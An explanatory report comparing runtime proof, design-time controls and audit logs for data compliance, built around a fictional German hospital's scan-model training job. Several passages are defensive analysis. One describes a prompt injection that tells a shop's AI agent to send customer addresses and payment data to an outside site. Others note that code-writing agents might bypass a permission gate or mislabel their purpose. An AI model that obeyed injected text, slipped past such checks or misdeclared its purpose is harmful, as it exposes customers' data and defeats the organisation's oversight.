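# Requiring Proof at Run Time That a Distributed Computing Workload Is Permitted, Compared with Audit Logs and Design-Time Controls

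## What it means to prove that a workload is permitted

Laws and contracts limit the data a program may use, the countries in which it may run, the companies that may operate the machines and the software those machines may load. Compliance with these conditions can be checked at three stages. A design-time control is a safeguard fixed before the system operates, such as a network with no route to a forbidden country or a certificate from an earlier audit. A runtime proof is evidence that software checks before or while the work runs, blocking the work or its output without it. An audit log is a record of what the system did, kept for later review. Regulators commonly use certificates and logs, but whether they could also demand runtime proof for work spread over many machines and several operators is a newer and much less settled question.

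### One hospital, four conditions

Take a German hospital that wants a better model for reading its scans. It starts from an existing model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the hospital's own images. The job runs in data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin, with overflow capacity in Virginia for busy hours. It carries four conditions:

1. The patients consented to research use of their scans.
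2. Processing stays in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).
3. No operator is subject to a barred foreign authority.
4. The job uses only an approved model version and an approved training procedure.

This hospital is fictional, but its second condition resembles a less strict rule in German law. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, section 393 of the social code (Book V) has since July 2024 allowed cloud services to process German healthcare providers' patient data only in Germany, elsewhere in the EEA, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. BVMed, the German medical technology association, lists further duties under the same section, including that the cloud service have an independent security report (the "C5 Type 2") and that the body processing the data have an establishment in Germany.

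Virginia plainly breaks the second condition. It can still end up in the job because overflow is often a setting that someone chose for other reasons, long before the job existed. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, has a setting called flex routing that lets queries from European customers run in the United States, Canada or Australia at peak demand. It is on by default for eligible customers whose accounts date from after March 25, 2026, though administrators can switch it off. Flex routing covers answering queries, not training, but as in the hospital's case, work moves when capacity runs short and nobody decides anything about the particular job. In TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*, Alistair Macrae of the security firm e2e-assure warns that a gateway that fails over to another region at peak load breaks residency instantly.

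Some conditions stay satisfied longer than others. A model version stays approved until someone withdraws the approval, but consent is less stable. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes a similar case, a study of fluid on the brain in infants, and lists informed, explicit and revocable consent among the duties. For children, consent also depends on age and a parent's authorisation. A data centre in Dublin satisfies the second condition, on location, but can fail the third, on legal control, if its operator answers to a foreign government.

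Suppose that Frankfurt and Dublin are full and the scheduling software tries to run the job in Virginia. With a design-time control, the hospital's engineers have already blocked its account from starting machines outside the chosen regions, so the job waits. With runtime proof, the Virginia machine must supply evidence of its location, operator and software before it receives the key that decrypts the scans. It cannot prove that it is in Europe, so it gets no key. With only an audit log, the job runs in Virginia and leaves an entry that an auditor finds the next day or the next year.

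| | Design-time control | Runtime proof | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The consent procedure, the permitted regions, the choice of operators, the model and training code | The consent status of these scans, the place and operator of this machine, the software it has loaded | Entries for the scans, machines, operators and software that the job used |
| When | Before the system goes live, and after each change to it | Before the job starts, and again if it moves or a condition lapses | Hours to years after the job |
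| Who sees the result | The hospital's engineers, the certifier, sometimes the regulator | The software that guards the scans; the regulator too, if it receives a copy | Auditors, inspectors, courts |
| On failure | The system does not go live, or the forbidden route does not exist | The job waits or stops, or its output stays locked | Investigation, repair and penalties, after the scans have travelled |

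Cloud companies sort controls roughly this way. AWS's *Control behavior and guidance* distinguishes preventive controls, which disallow actions that would violate a policy, proactive controls, which scan a resource before the system creates it, and detective controls, which raise an alert about a resource that already violates a policy. These categories match the table only loosely, because an AWS rule against foreign regions is a design decision that an engineer writes once, but AWS's software applies it to every later request. Such a rule lacks fresh evidence about the particular job, so it can keep the hospital's account out of Virginia without anyone having shown whose scans are in the job or which training code is about to run.

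### The parts of a runtime check

A workload is a unit of computing work, such as a training job or a batch of model queries, together with the code, data and machines it uses. Engineers often use the word for the software alone. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a working draft at the internet's main standards body, defines a workload as an executable software entity that can have many running instances. It notes that the number of instances changes as the system grows, shrinks or recovers from a failure. For the hospital, this means that a check on the machines in Frankfurt at midnight covers none of the instances that appear in Dublin an hour later.

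Two components do the checking. In the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, the policy decision point evaluates the policies and computes an answer, and the policy enforcement point carries out that answer when a request arrives. For the hospital, the decision point would be a service that evaluates the four conditions, and the enforcement point might be the server that holds the decryption keys. If the decision point refuses a job but nothing blocks the job's access to the scans, the job can still read them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make this distinction for programs in which a language model chooses each next step. Such a program may be able to choose whether to consult the decision point, which they call voluntary compliance. They hold that only an architecture in which no action can bypass the check gives guarantees that an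 outsider can verify. The older name for that property is complete mediation.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines evidence as a set of claims that one party produces about itself and another party appraises. In remote attestation, a machine supplies this evidence as a signed statement, rooted in its hardware, of the software and settings it started with. A verifier compares the statement with known good values and passes its finding to the party that has to decide. One of the paper's examples, close to the hospital's case, is a healthcare system that sends patient records only to machines known to be in a good state. According to the paper, the exchange can fail because the verifier rejects the evidence, the deciding party finds the verifier's answer insufficient, or the verifier is unreachable. The designer must choose what happens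 when the verifier is unreachable. A system that fails closed blocks the work when it cannot complete the check. A system that fails open lets the work proceed, which makes a requirement for runtime proof hard to distinguish from a requirement to keep logs.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines it by three assurances: outsiders cannot view the data in use there, alter that data, or alter the code. Outsiders include the machine's operating system, its administrators and the company that owns it, which makes the environment attractive to a hospital renting other people's computers. The paper excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the chip and attacks that only stop the machine from working from these assurances.

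### Permission, code, output and record

Someone who says they can prove that the hospital's job was compliant might mean any of four things, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

Proving that a workload is permitted may mean proving that the job had permission to run. Permission is a judgment that the conditions held, based on the evidence available at some moment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) distinguishes "eligible to execute" from "executed", and both from whether anyone observed the outcome and found it acceptable. An authentic approval can be out of date. If a patient withdraws consent on Tuesday, Monday's approval is no longer good for a job that starts on Wednesday, even if its signature is valid. The paper proposes repeating the check immediately before the step that matters, including whether anyone has revoked the authority or already used a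 single-use approval.

Permission can also be checked in parts. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes a hospital that lets a clinic run a training job on one of its datasets. A verifier at the hospital's boundary can use signed documents to establish which dataset and study the request concerns, that the operation is training, that the dates are valid, and that the authority traces back to a trusted issuer. Patient consent is left to the hospital's local records, and the local system may still refuse the request. Approval at the boundary therefore only allows the request to enter and does not establish the first of the four conditions.

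Proof that a workload is permitted might also mean proof that the right code ran. Attestation can support this by showing that a machine in Dublin loaded the approved training program and nothing else. But this doesn't prove that the data was permitted, because the same program would also run on the scans of a patient who had refused consent.

A further claim is that the output is correct, which can mean two things. In the computational sense, the finished model is exactly what the approved procedure yields from the declared scans. In the medical sense, the model finds the tumours, and the hospital needs clinical testing to show that, whatever cryptography it uses. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses the computational sense with a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a computation followed its rules without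 seeing the private inputs. The proof shows that a fine-tuned language model was produced from a public starting model, using a declared training program and a dataset to which the trainer committed in advance. Each training step takes roughly 17 to 31 seconds to prove, while checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second.

Akgül and colleagues also argue that trusted execution environments alone cannot establish which data went into training. The Confidential Computing Consortium holds that protecting both code and data lets one trust the results. Both seem right, because the hardware protects the computation but doesn't verify which data entered it. The approved code can narrow that gap considerably if it also computes a fingerprint of the scans it loads and includes it in the signed evidence, but someone has to write that step and someone has to check the fingerprint against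 the consent register.

Finally, they might mean only that a record exists. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which strangers rent out their computers to answer AI queries, and it uses a different tool for each of three questions. Signed receipts show that the buyer and seller acknowledge a job. A public log that only allows new entries to be added shows whether the operator has hidden or rewritten anything. Checking whether the seller computed what it promised requires an audit, which for AI queries takes about as much computing as running the job again. Lin and Zhang are promoting their own system, but the distinction between these questions doesn't depend on whether their market works.

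*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) sketches a design that includes all of these. A fixed policy derives the permission from signed facts. If a fact is the result of a computation, it counts only with a proof that approved code produced it. Each decision then goes into a log in which every entry depends on the ones before it, so altering an old entry invalidates the later ones. The log protects entries only from later tampering and doesn't correct any that were false when they were recorded.

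### What each approach can do about a breach

Kaptein and colleagues divide the field into checks made before an action, which can prevent a violation, and checks of the logs afterwards, which can only detect one. They rank prior checks above log checks without qualification, and treat logs as the fallback for organisations that do not control the machines and receive only records from the operator. The hospital could easily be in that position in Dublin.

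The ranking is hard to dispute for patient scans. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) points out that later entries can record a harmful effect, compensate for it or escalate it, but cannot "make the original effect unhappen". It counts disclosure as such an effect, even when the data leaves through a nominally read-only query. Once the scans have reached Virginia, the hospital can demand their deletion but can never be quite sure that nobody kept a copy.

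Detection can also prevent violations, because people who expect to be caught behave better. Lin and Zhang rely entirely on this effect. Their scheme holds back a seller's earnings for some days, audits a few jobs at random and confiscates the earnings of anyone found to have cheated. This can work well where the loss is money, but in the hospital it would protect future patients more than current ones.

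A runtime check prevents a breach only if there is no other route to the data, and *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) notes that a positive decision is not evidence of that. If an administrator in Frankfurt copies the scans to a laptop, the decision point's record shows no violation. A single check before a task begins also cannot cover every policy. Of the eight examples that Kaptein and colleagues list, software can evaluate three at that point, including whether the program still matches its registered fingerprint. The other five depend on what the program has done so far or is about to do.

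Design-time controls can make a violation impossible, which audit logs and run-time proof cannot. If the hospital has no account in Virginia and no network path to it, a scheduling error cannot send the scans there, even when no verifier is running. The guarantee covers only the routes the designers closed, and lasts only as long as the system stays as they left it. AWS's *Controls that enhance data residency protection* exempts certain global services from its regional restrictions, including the one that manages identities. Microsoft lets administrators change the flex routing setting at any time, so if a hospital chose "do not allow" in April, a person or program must check the setting when a job runs to know whether it still applies.

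## The case for requiring proof before a workload runs

A setting that was right in April may be wrong when a job runs in June, and a log will show this only after the data has left. Advocates of a mandatory check at the moment of use add that software now acts much faster than anyone can review it. *Technical Enforcement of the European GDPR and Global Data-Protection Constraints* (2026), by Sangam Das, an independent inventor in Odisha, India, makes this argument at length. An AI agent (a program in which a language model picks each next step) can log in legitimately and read several databases it may lawfully access. It can then combine them in a way that nobody assessed, settle on a purpose and send the result abroad before a privacy officer could step in. Even if the company's written privacy policy is correct, the software can run without checking it.

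The other half of the argument is that some harm cannot be undone. In *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)* (2026), Das writes that the internet has protocols for moving data and securing channels but none for "finality", his term for the moment when a machine's instruction becomes a real-world act. His examples in *From Organizational Safeguards to Execution-Time Enforcement*, a reply to an EU consultation, include data leaving the EU's jurisdiction and a payment settling. The consultation dealt with binding corporate rules, the internal rules under which a multinational group may send personal data out of Europe. Das calls them "binding, but not blocking". A company must suspend transfers once it can no longer ensure that the data is protected, but its systems keep sending data until somebody stops them.

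The argument from irreversible harm is stronger for disclosure than for payments, because a bank can often send a payment back.

### How the gate would work

Das's worked example is an online shop with about 40 employees and an AI customer-service agent. A customer asks where order 81472 is. Das describes eight stages, which come down to six steps:

1. The agent drafts the act it proposes: send the delivery status of order 81472 to customer 2184, in that customer's logged-in session, for customer support. Das calls this a candidate act.
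2. A gateway holds the act back. The agent can keep computing, but something that the message needs in order to go out, such as an open network path, stays unavailable.
3. Software writes the details of the act in a fixed order, adds the version number of the current rules and a single-use number, and computes a hash of the whole. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
4. A protected component outside the agent's control checks identity, purpose, data, recipient, destination and revocation. It puts narrow questions to separate data stores, such as whether this order belongs to this customer, and releases only the fields that the purpose requires. A single "no" blocks the act.
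5. If every answer is yes, the component signs a permit for that hash, with an expiry time and the name of the one gateway that may use it.
6. The gateway computes the hash again from the message it is about to send and compares it with the permit. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the permission or changed the rules in the meantime. Then it marks the permit as used and sends the message, in one indivisible operation.

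The second check catches changes made between approval and use. If someone raises a refund from €79 to €790 after approval, the hash no longer matches and the refund fails. The scheme also handles prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Das imagines a message that tells the agent to send a customer's home address, payment details and purchase history to an outside site. Even if the model is fooled and drafts the request, the shop's rules don't allow the disclosure, so the request gets no permit. This is a strength because the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

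The purpose check is weaker than the others because it relies on the purpose that the requesting program declares. An agent gathering delivery data for a marketing campaign could label its request "customer support". In the shop, the request would still fail because the advertising platform is not a permitted recipient. The hospital may have no other check that would catch a false label, since the same staff could use the same scans and machines to build either a research model or a commercial product.

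Remote attestation does not fill this gap. A companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality* (2026), treats appraising a machine and authorising a particular operation on it as separate steps.

Das has published a Python prototype that uses invented customer data, keeps all the supposedly separate data stores inside one program, and writes an entry to a local database instead of causing a real outside effect. He acknowledges that an administrator who controls that program could read everything in it. The prototype shows that ordinary software can carry out the sequence, but it doesn't test whether a company can close every other way out of its network.

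Das's technical texts on the proposal are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write one, the opinions are the author's alone, and the drafts have no formal status. His are individual submissions, which *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020) describes as drafts that people pursue outside a working group.

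Das's consultation reply was about the European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 1/2026 on the Application for Approval* (2026). The Board lists him as an individual from India, and its staff screen replies only to block unauthorised submissions such as spam. He has also posted on a European Commission platform, where users can share opinions, papers and videos in the Apply AI Alliance's *Share Your AI Content* channel. Neither the IETF nor the EU has endorsed the scheme. Das has patent applications pending on related ideas, so he could gain financially if a regulator required their use.

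Das writes that software cannot settle whether a legal basis for processing data is valid or whether a transfer abroad is lawful. Lawyers, regulators or the organisation itself must decide that, and the gate enforces the rule they supply. He sees a strong fit with two principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: using data only for a stated purpose, and using no more of it than necessary. For security, he sees a partial fit.

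Das also reserves the design for high-criticality systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure or handle highly sensitive personal data. He argues that its cost and rigidity would be out of proportion to the risk for most commercial systems. The hospital's scans easily qualify, but most of what his own 40-person shop does would not. He suggests that such a firm could begin with a few risky actions, such as refunds and file exports.

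### Authority in Europe, computation abroad

The permission check can run in a different country from the computer that does the work. In *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It* (2026), Das separates a compute plane, whose machines may be anywhere, from an authority plane, which controls whether their results may take effect. In one of his examples, a hospital in a country that lacks the hardware for advanced medical AI sends patient data to a foreign model, which returns a probable diagnosis. Before that diagnosis can be written into the national medical record, an authority in the hospital's country must issue a permit and a gateway there must check it. The permit wouldn't cover a request to export the patient's whole record.

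Das's platform post, *Authority Can Stay European Even if Computation Crosses Borders*, applies the split between authority and computation to small European firms. An authority layer in Europe checks the conditions on privacy, jurisdiction and AI governance before computation begins and again before releasing the output. Release also requires a receipt and an "algorithmic logic fingerprint", which confirms that the approved model or procedure did the work. The firm keeps the full receipt, and auditors can use a minimal version.

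Das uses the term "algorithmic logic fingerprint" differently in the consultation reply, where it means something that ties a job to its purpose, legal basis, jurisdiction and time limits. Anyone building the system from these texts would have to choose between the two meanings.

The post compares the split to card payments, in which a shop starts a transaction but banks and payment networks decide whether it goes through. This makes the design look stronger than it is, because a bank that declines a payment still has the money, while a foreign operator that has received readable scans keeps them whatever a European gateway later does with the output. Das acknowledges that the split does not override foreign law or stop a foreign provider from seeing data that reaches it in readable form. He leaves that problem to encryption, trusted execution environments and other safeguards.

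So for the German hospital, the protection has to come from the first check, before the scans go out. Das offers the split as an alternative to keeping data at home, but a hospital bound by a residency rule isn't allowed to use it.

### Rules that depend on what came before

Speed and irreversibility are reasons to stop a breach in advance, but design-time controls can do that too. A network with no route to Virginia, for example, works in advance and at machine speed. The case for checking at run time comes from Kaptein and colleagues, who argue that the violations organisations care about often lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database is harmless on its own, and so is emailing an outside address, but sending the email after reading the database may leak data. An access rule that ignores history can only forbid one of the two actions altogether or allow both.

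They express each rule j as a function:

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s* the step it proposes, and Σ a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. Access control typically uses only A and the type of action, so it is a special case that leaves out the history. A policy engine then combines n rules into one score:

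v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)

Two rules with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.28. The engine can let the step proceed, change the course of the task or end it. The combined score equals the chance of breaking at least one rule only if violations are independent, and rules about leaks overlap a good deal. One example rule's score is also hard to interpret as a probability, because it is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data touched so far divided by the top of the scale. The paper is conceptual, has no experiments and lists the calibration of such scores among its open problems.

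Kaptein and colleagues conclude that checking logs afterwards "cannot satisfy regulatory requirements that demand prevention". This is nearly true by definition. It is harder to determine which requirements demand prevention, and many require less. The GDPR's article on security, for example, requires measures appropriate to the risk.

The argument about sequences also fits agents better than it fits fixed programs. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so its history matters. The hospital's training job runs one approved program from start to finish, and a person could review it before it starts. But the circumstances around the job can change, as when a patient withdraws consent or the scheduler moves work to another machine. Those changes call for a check at run time, but a simpler one that doesn't need to score everything the job has done.

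*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues for a mandatory gate because machines act faster than people can respond. Identity systems determine who may act but not whether a particular action should go ahead. Fatmi's system converts equivalent requests to one standard form, then permits, denies or defers each one. The tool that performs the action accepts only requests with a matching signed permit. Deferred requests go to a person, which brings back some of the speed problem. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review.

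Fatmi, whose own organisation makes Faramesh, tested it on a single computer. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million copies of one request never caused it to execute twice. The paper also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit. Read literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the absence of any successful bypass, and a rate of 7 in 10,000 would matter for patient scans.

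### What a gate would still have to get right

A log cannot prevent a disclosure, and a gate may also fail to prevent one if its rules are wrong or out of date. In his consultation reply, Das promises that transfers will stop automatically once a destination country no longer protects the data, with "no discretionary override". But somebody must first judge that the country no longer protects the data and enter that judgment in the system. Until then, the gate will keep approving transfers, each with a valid signature. Fatmi treats the correctness of an agent's intentions as out of scope.

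The gate also needs complete mediation, as Das accepts, which is hard to secure against agents that write and run code. Such an agent might call a tool directly or start a separate process, and Kaptein and colleagues assume that the architecture provides full interception rather than proving it. This is a problem for the case because improvising agents are the main reason for wanting a gate and also the programs most likely to get past one.

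Requiring proof before a workload runs also delays work and blocks some that is lawful. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine that blocks every task has no violations but also no useful output. They propose maximising useful work while keeping expected violations under a budget, B. At B = 0.1, an organisation tolerates an average of 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. A risk officer might accept that for misdirected emails, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand for prevention. A regulator who took that demand literally for patient scans would have to set the budget for that rule at zero and accept more false refusals.

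False refusals can do irreversible harm too. In another of Das's examples, a foreign AI system forecasts a flood, and a national gateway must approve the emergency alert to mobile phones in three districts. If the gateway fails closed and the component that issues permits is offline, nobody gets the warning. Das allows for a separate policy that provides "another safe behavior" when a check cannot finish. For a flood alert, that presumably means sending the warning unchecked, and someone would have to write that exception in advance.

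## The case for keeping records and checking them afterwards

A gateway that fails closed can hold back a flood warning or keep a doctor from a patient's history. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, describes a physician treating an emergency patient whose records belong to another medical practice. She has no standing right to read them. Under the paper's proposal, she presents her medical ID, briefly explains the emergency and gets temporary access, and the system logs her explanation and the access. Auditors periodically review these entries, and a doctor who invents an emergency faces legal and professional consequences. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane in front of a fire alarm.

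When someone cites an emergency to open a patient's records, the software that grants access can't tell whether the emergency is real, but a reviewer with the patient's notes often can a week later. Advocates of audit logs hold that compliance with many rules is likewise easier to judge afterwards, and that a system that must decide immediately will refuse a good deal of lawful work.

### Judging after the event

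*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) is the classic statement of the argument. It calls for the use of information to be transparent enough that people can determine whether a particular use was appropriate and hold those who misuse it to account. Its main example is Alice, the mother of a chronically ill child, who buys books about the illness, searches the web and joins support groups. An employer later turns her down, and she suspects that a background check flagged her as a likely health expense. Weitzner and colleagues think the employer's decision did the harm, so a policy built on secrecy, which would focus on whether the bookshop or the chat service leaked her data, misses the point. Alice may be quite happy for people to know that she cares about the illness.

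Weitzner and colleagues base their model on the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets credit bureaus collect and analyse data fairly freely but restricts how anyone may use the results. Lenders and employers may use a credit report, but marketers may not. Consumers can see their files and demand corrections, and anyone who refuses a loan because of a report must identify the data behind the refusal. Weitzner and colleagues treat the Act's four decades in force as evidence of success, though they give no figures for errors or misuse.

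The argument fits some of the German hospital's conditions better than others. If an insurer raises a patient's premium because of a scan, a rule about use applies however the insurer got the scan. But the hospital breaks the rule that processing stay in Europe as soon as the scans are in Virginia, even if nobody there opens a file.

People and institutions mostly follow rules because they know them and expect consequences for breaking them, and few rules are enforced by physical barriers. Weitzner and colleagues write, "Perfect compliance is not the proper standard by which to judge laws". On this view, requiring proof before every action holds computers to a standard that society applies almost nowhere else.

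Feigenbaum and colleagues add cases in which a prior check would defeat the purpose of the rule. US copyright law lets a researcher copy an article for a small research group but not for the whole university, and she can't know how she wants to use the article until she has read it. An officer who needs a warrant only for certain nationalities may have to open the communication to learn the nationalities involved. In other cases, people still disagree about what counts as appropriate use, so nobody can write a complete rule for a machine to apply. Checking beforehand also costs money, so banks often don't check the signatures on small cheques until somebody disputes one.

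Kaptein and colleagues, who advocate run-time checks, concede that a person who sees the full context "can exercise judgment that no policy function can replicate". They are referring to approval before an action, but someone reviewing the action afterwards has more context, including what it led to.

Later writers have given accountability a wider meaning. *Accountability as the Basis for Regulating Privacy* (2021) criticises existing regulation for usually dealing with privacy only after harm has occurred. It favours giving companies more choice of safeguards than they had under the older "command and control" model. Accountability in this sense includes preparing beforehand as well as assigning blame afterwards, which is close to its meaning in European data protection law.

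### What European law requires

European law already requires records, though mostly not the kind that would catch the job in Virginia. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles for processing personal data, such as lawfulness and use only for stated purposes. Article 5(2) makes the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) responsible for following them and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". According to the European Data Protection Board, organisations do this by documenting their practices and choices. A hospital that cannot show that its patients consented can therefore be in breach even without evidence that they refused.

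Article 30 of the GDPR also requires a record of processing activities. This record lists each kind of processing, with its purposes, the categories of people and data involved, the recipients and any transfers abroad. The hospital would write one entry for training diagnostic models and would not need to add another each time a job runs, so its record could list only Frankfurt and Dublin on the day the scans went to Virginia.

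The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring what an engineer would call a log. Its Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention consent or the place of processing, and it doesn't require that tampering with the logs be detectable.

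Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change the period, and both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. A hospital that rents machines in Dublin may control few of the logs. A patient who learns of a misuse eight months later may find that everyone who held the logs has lawfully deleted them.

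As of December 2026, none of these AI Act duties applies. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March, still expected the high-risk rules to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

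A model that reads scans would normally be classed with medical devices. If the same type and model is already on the market in August 2028, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, or by August 2, 2030 if it is intended for use by public authorities.

### How a log can reveal tampering

An ordinary log is only as reliable as the people who can edit it. A hash chain makes their edits visible by computing each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

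h_j = H(h_{j−1} ∥ e_j)

Here e_j is the entry in position j, ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always outputs 32 bytes. The chain starts from h_0 = 0.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number of scans in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The hospital's log has four entries. Later, someone who wants to hide the 45 scans in Virginia changes that number to 5.

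| Entry | Original chain | Chain after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frankfurt, 12 scans | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Virginia, 45 scans (edited to 5) | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 3 × 12 + 5 = 41 |
| 3. Dublin, 30 scans | 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, keep 73 | 3 × 41 + 30 = 153, keep 53 |
| 4. Frankfurt, 21 scans | 3 × 73 + 21 = 240, keep 40 | 3 × 53 + 21 = 180, keep 80 |

Before the edit, the hospital sent the final hash, 40, to its auditor. When she recomputes the chain from the edited log, she gets 80, so she knows someone has changed the log. If she also kept the earlier hashes, she can see that the mismatch begins at entry two.

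A forger can easily cheat the toy function. After cutting entry two to 5 scans, the forger can raise entry three from 30 to 50, and the chain ends in 40 again. Nobody has published a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves the general result that anyone who produces two different histories with the same final hash has also found a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output.

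This protection depends on the auditor's copy. An operator who controls the whole log can edit entry two, recompute everything after it and present a valid chain. He can also remove the last few entries. An entry is protected only once a hash covering it reaches someone the operator does not control. If the hospital sends its hash at midnight, the operator can rewrite that day's entries until then.

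A chain is awkward when the auditor wants to check one entry, because she also needs all the later ones. A Merkle tree solves this. Software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2²⁰, that takes 20 rounds. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the operator provides the entry and 20 neighbouring hashes, one from each round. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbour and hashes again, then does the same with each remaining neighbour and compares the final hash with the root she already holds. Twenty hashes of 32 bytes come to 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more hash to the proof.

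The auditor can do this without reading other patients' entries. Kao, who works for a company that builds AI systems for regulated industries, keeps only fixed-size hashes and a signature for each event, so that even the length of a record reveals nothing. But checking the hashes requires the original details of the event. If the hospital has deleted those details, an auditor can no longer use the hashes to establish what happened.

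### Events that nobody wrote down

Neither a chain nor a tree reveals an event that never entered the log. If an administrator copies the scans to a laptop and no software records it, every hash still matches. Kao allows for an attacker who tries to suppress evidence, but the paper's proofs concern evidence that already exists. They show that one item cannot stand for two events, that outsiders cannot forge an item, and that nobody can replace one recorded history with another under the same final hash.

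A hash also protects false entries, such as "consent valid" for a patient whose withdrawal a clerk has not yet registered.

A complete log needs complete mediation just as much as a gateway does. Weitzner and colleagues propose something like this, placing "accountability appliances" in front of data sources to mediate access, record transfers and track where data came from. Someone using the administrator's laptop can bypass both a gateway and a log, so the possibility of bypass is a poor argument for preferring logs. A better argument is that an appliance that records everything and refuses nothing can work with vague rules, because a person interprets them later.

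Auditors can also compare records from parties with different interests. The cloud company will send a bill for the machines in Virginia, and a bill with no matching entry in the hospital's log shows that a record is missing. This check works for rented computers but not for the laptop.

The law can make gaps in the records expensive. The GDPR puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the controller, so the hospital cannot ignore a missing month of records. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order the operators it supervises to retain data and documents, and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These powers become useful once someone suspects there was an event to record.

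A fuller log can also threaten privacy. Feigenbaum and colleagues observe that nobody wants every mouse click recorded and checked against a privacy policy, but that it is unclear how anyone could prove compliance without such a record. For the hospital, a complete log of who opened which scan, when and why would itself be sensitive medical information.

### What a 1% audit finds

Somebody also has to read the log. Software can check every entry for a simple fact such as the region of the machine, but questions of purpose or necessity need a person, and people can review only a sample. If auditors examine a randomly chosen share s of the events, and k of the events are breaches, the chance that the sample contains at least one breach is

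P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If s is 1%, an audit has a 1% chance of finding a single breach. For 100 breaches, each with an independent 1% chance of selection, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 300 breaches, it is about 95%. The formula assumes that the log records every breach and that the auditor recognises each one she checks. If half of the 100 breaches left no entry, the chance drops to about 39%.

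How the auditors draw the sample also matters. If they pick 1% of days at random and read everything from those days, and all 100 breaches happened on one night when Frankfurt was full, the chance of finding any of them is back to 1%.

A 1% audit is thus a reasonable way to discover repeated violations but a very poor way to discover a single serious one. A clinic whose staff routinely open files without good reason will probably get caught. A single transfer of the entire scan archive will probably go undetected unless it comes to light in another way, such as through a complaint. To find a single breach with 95% probability, auditors would have to read 95% of the log.

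A low audit rate also limits deterrence. Feigenbaum and colleagues report a definition under which someone is accountable for a policy if every violation carries some positive probability of punishment. A 1% audit meets that definition, but a small probability deters only if the punishment is large. They also count someone as punished only if he ends up worse off than if he had obeyed the rule. In their example, Bob steals a rare book and sells it for $5,000, so a $3,000 fine would not count as punishment because he would still keep $2,000.

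Suppose an operator saves €50,000 by running one prohibited job in Virginia. If the chance of discovery is 1%, an operator who weighs only the money will be deterred only by a penalty above €5 million. Now suppose the operator saves the same €50,000 through 100 small breaches worth €500 each, each with a 1% chance of discovery. The chance that auditors find at least one is 63%, and if one discovery leads them to the rest, a penalty of about €79,000 is enough.

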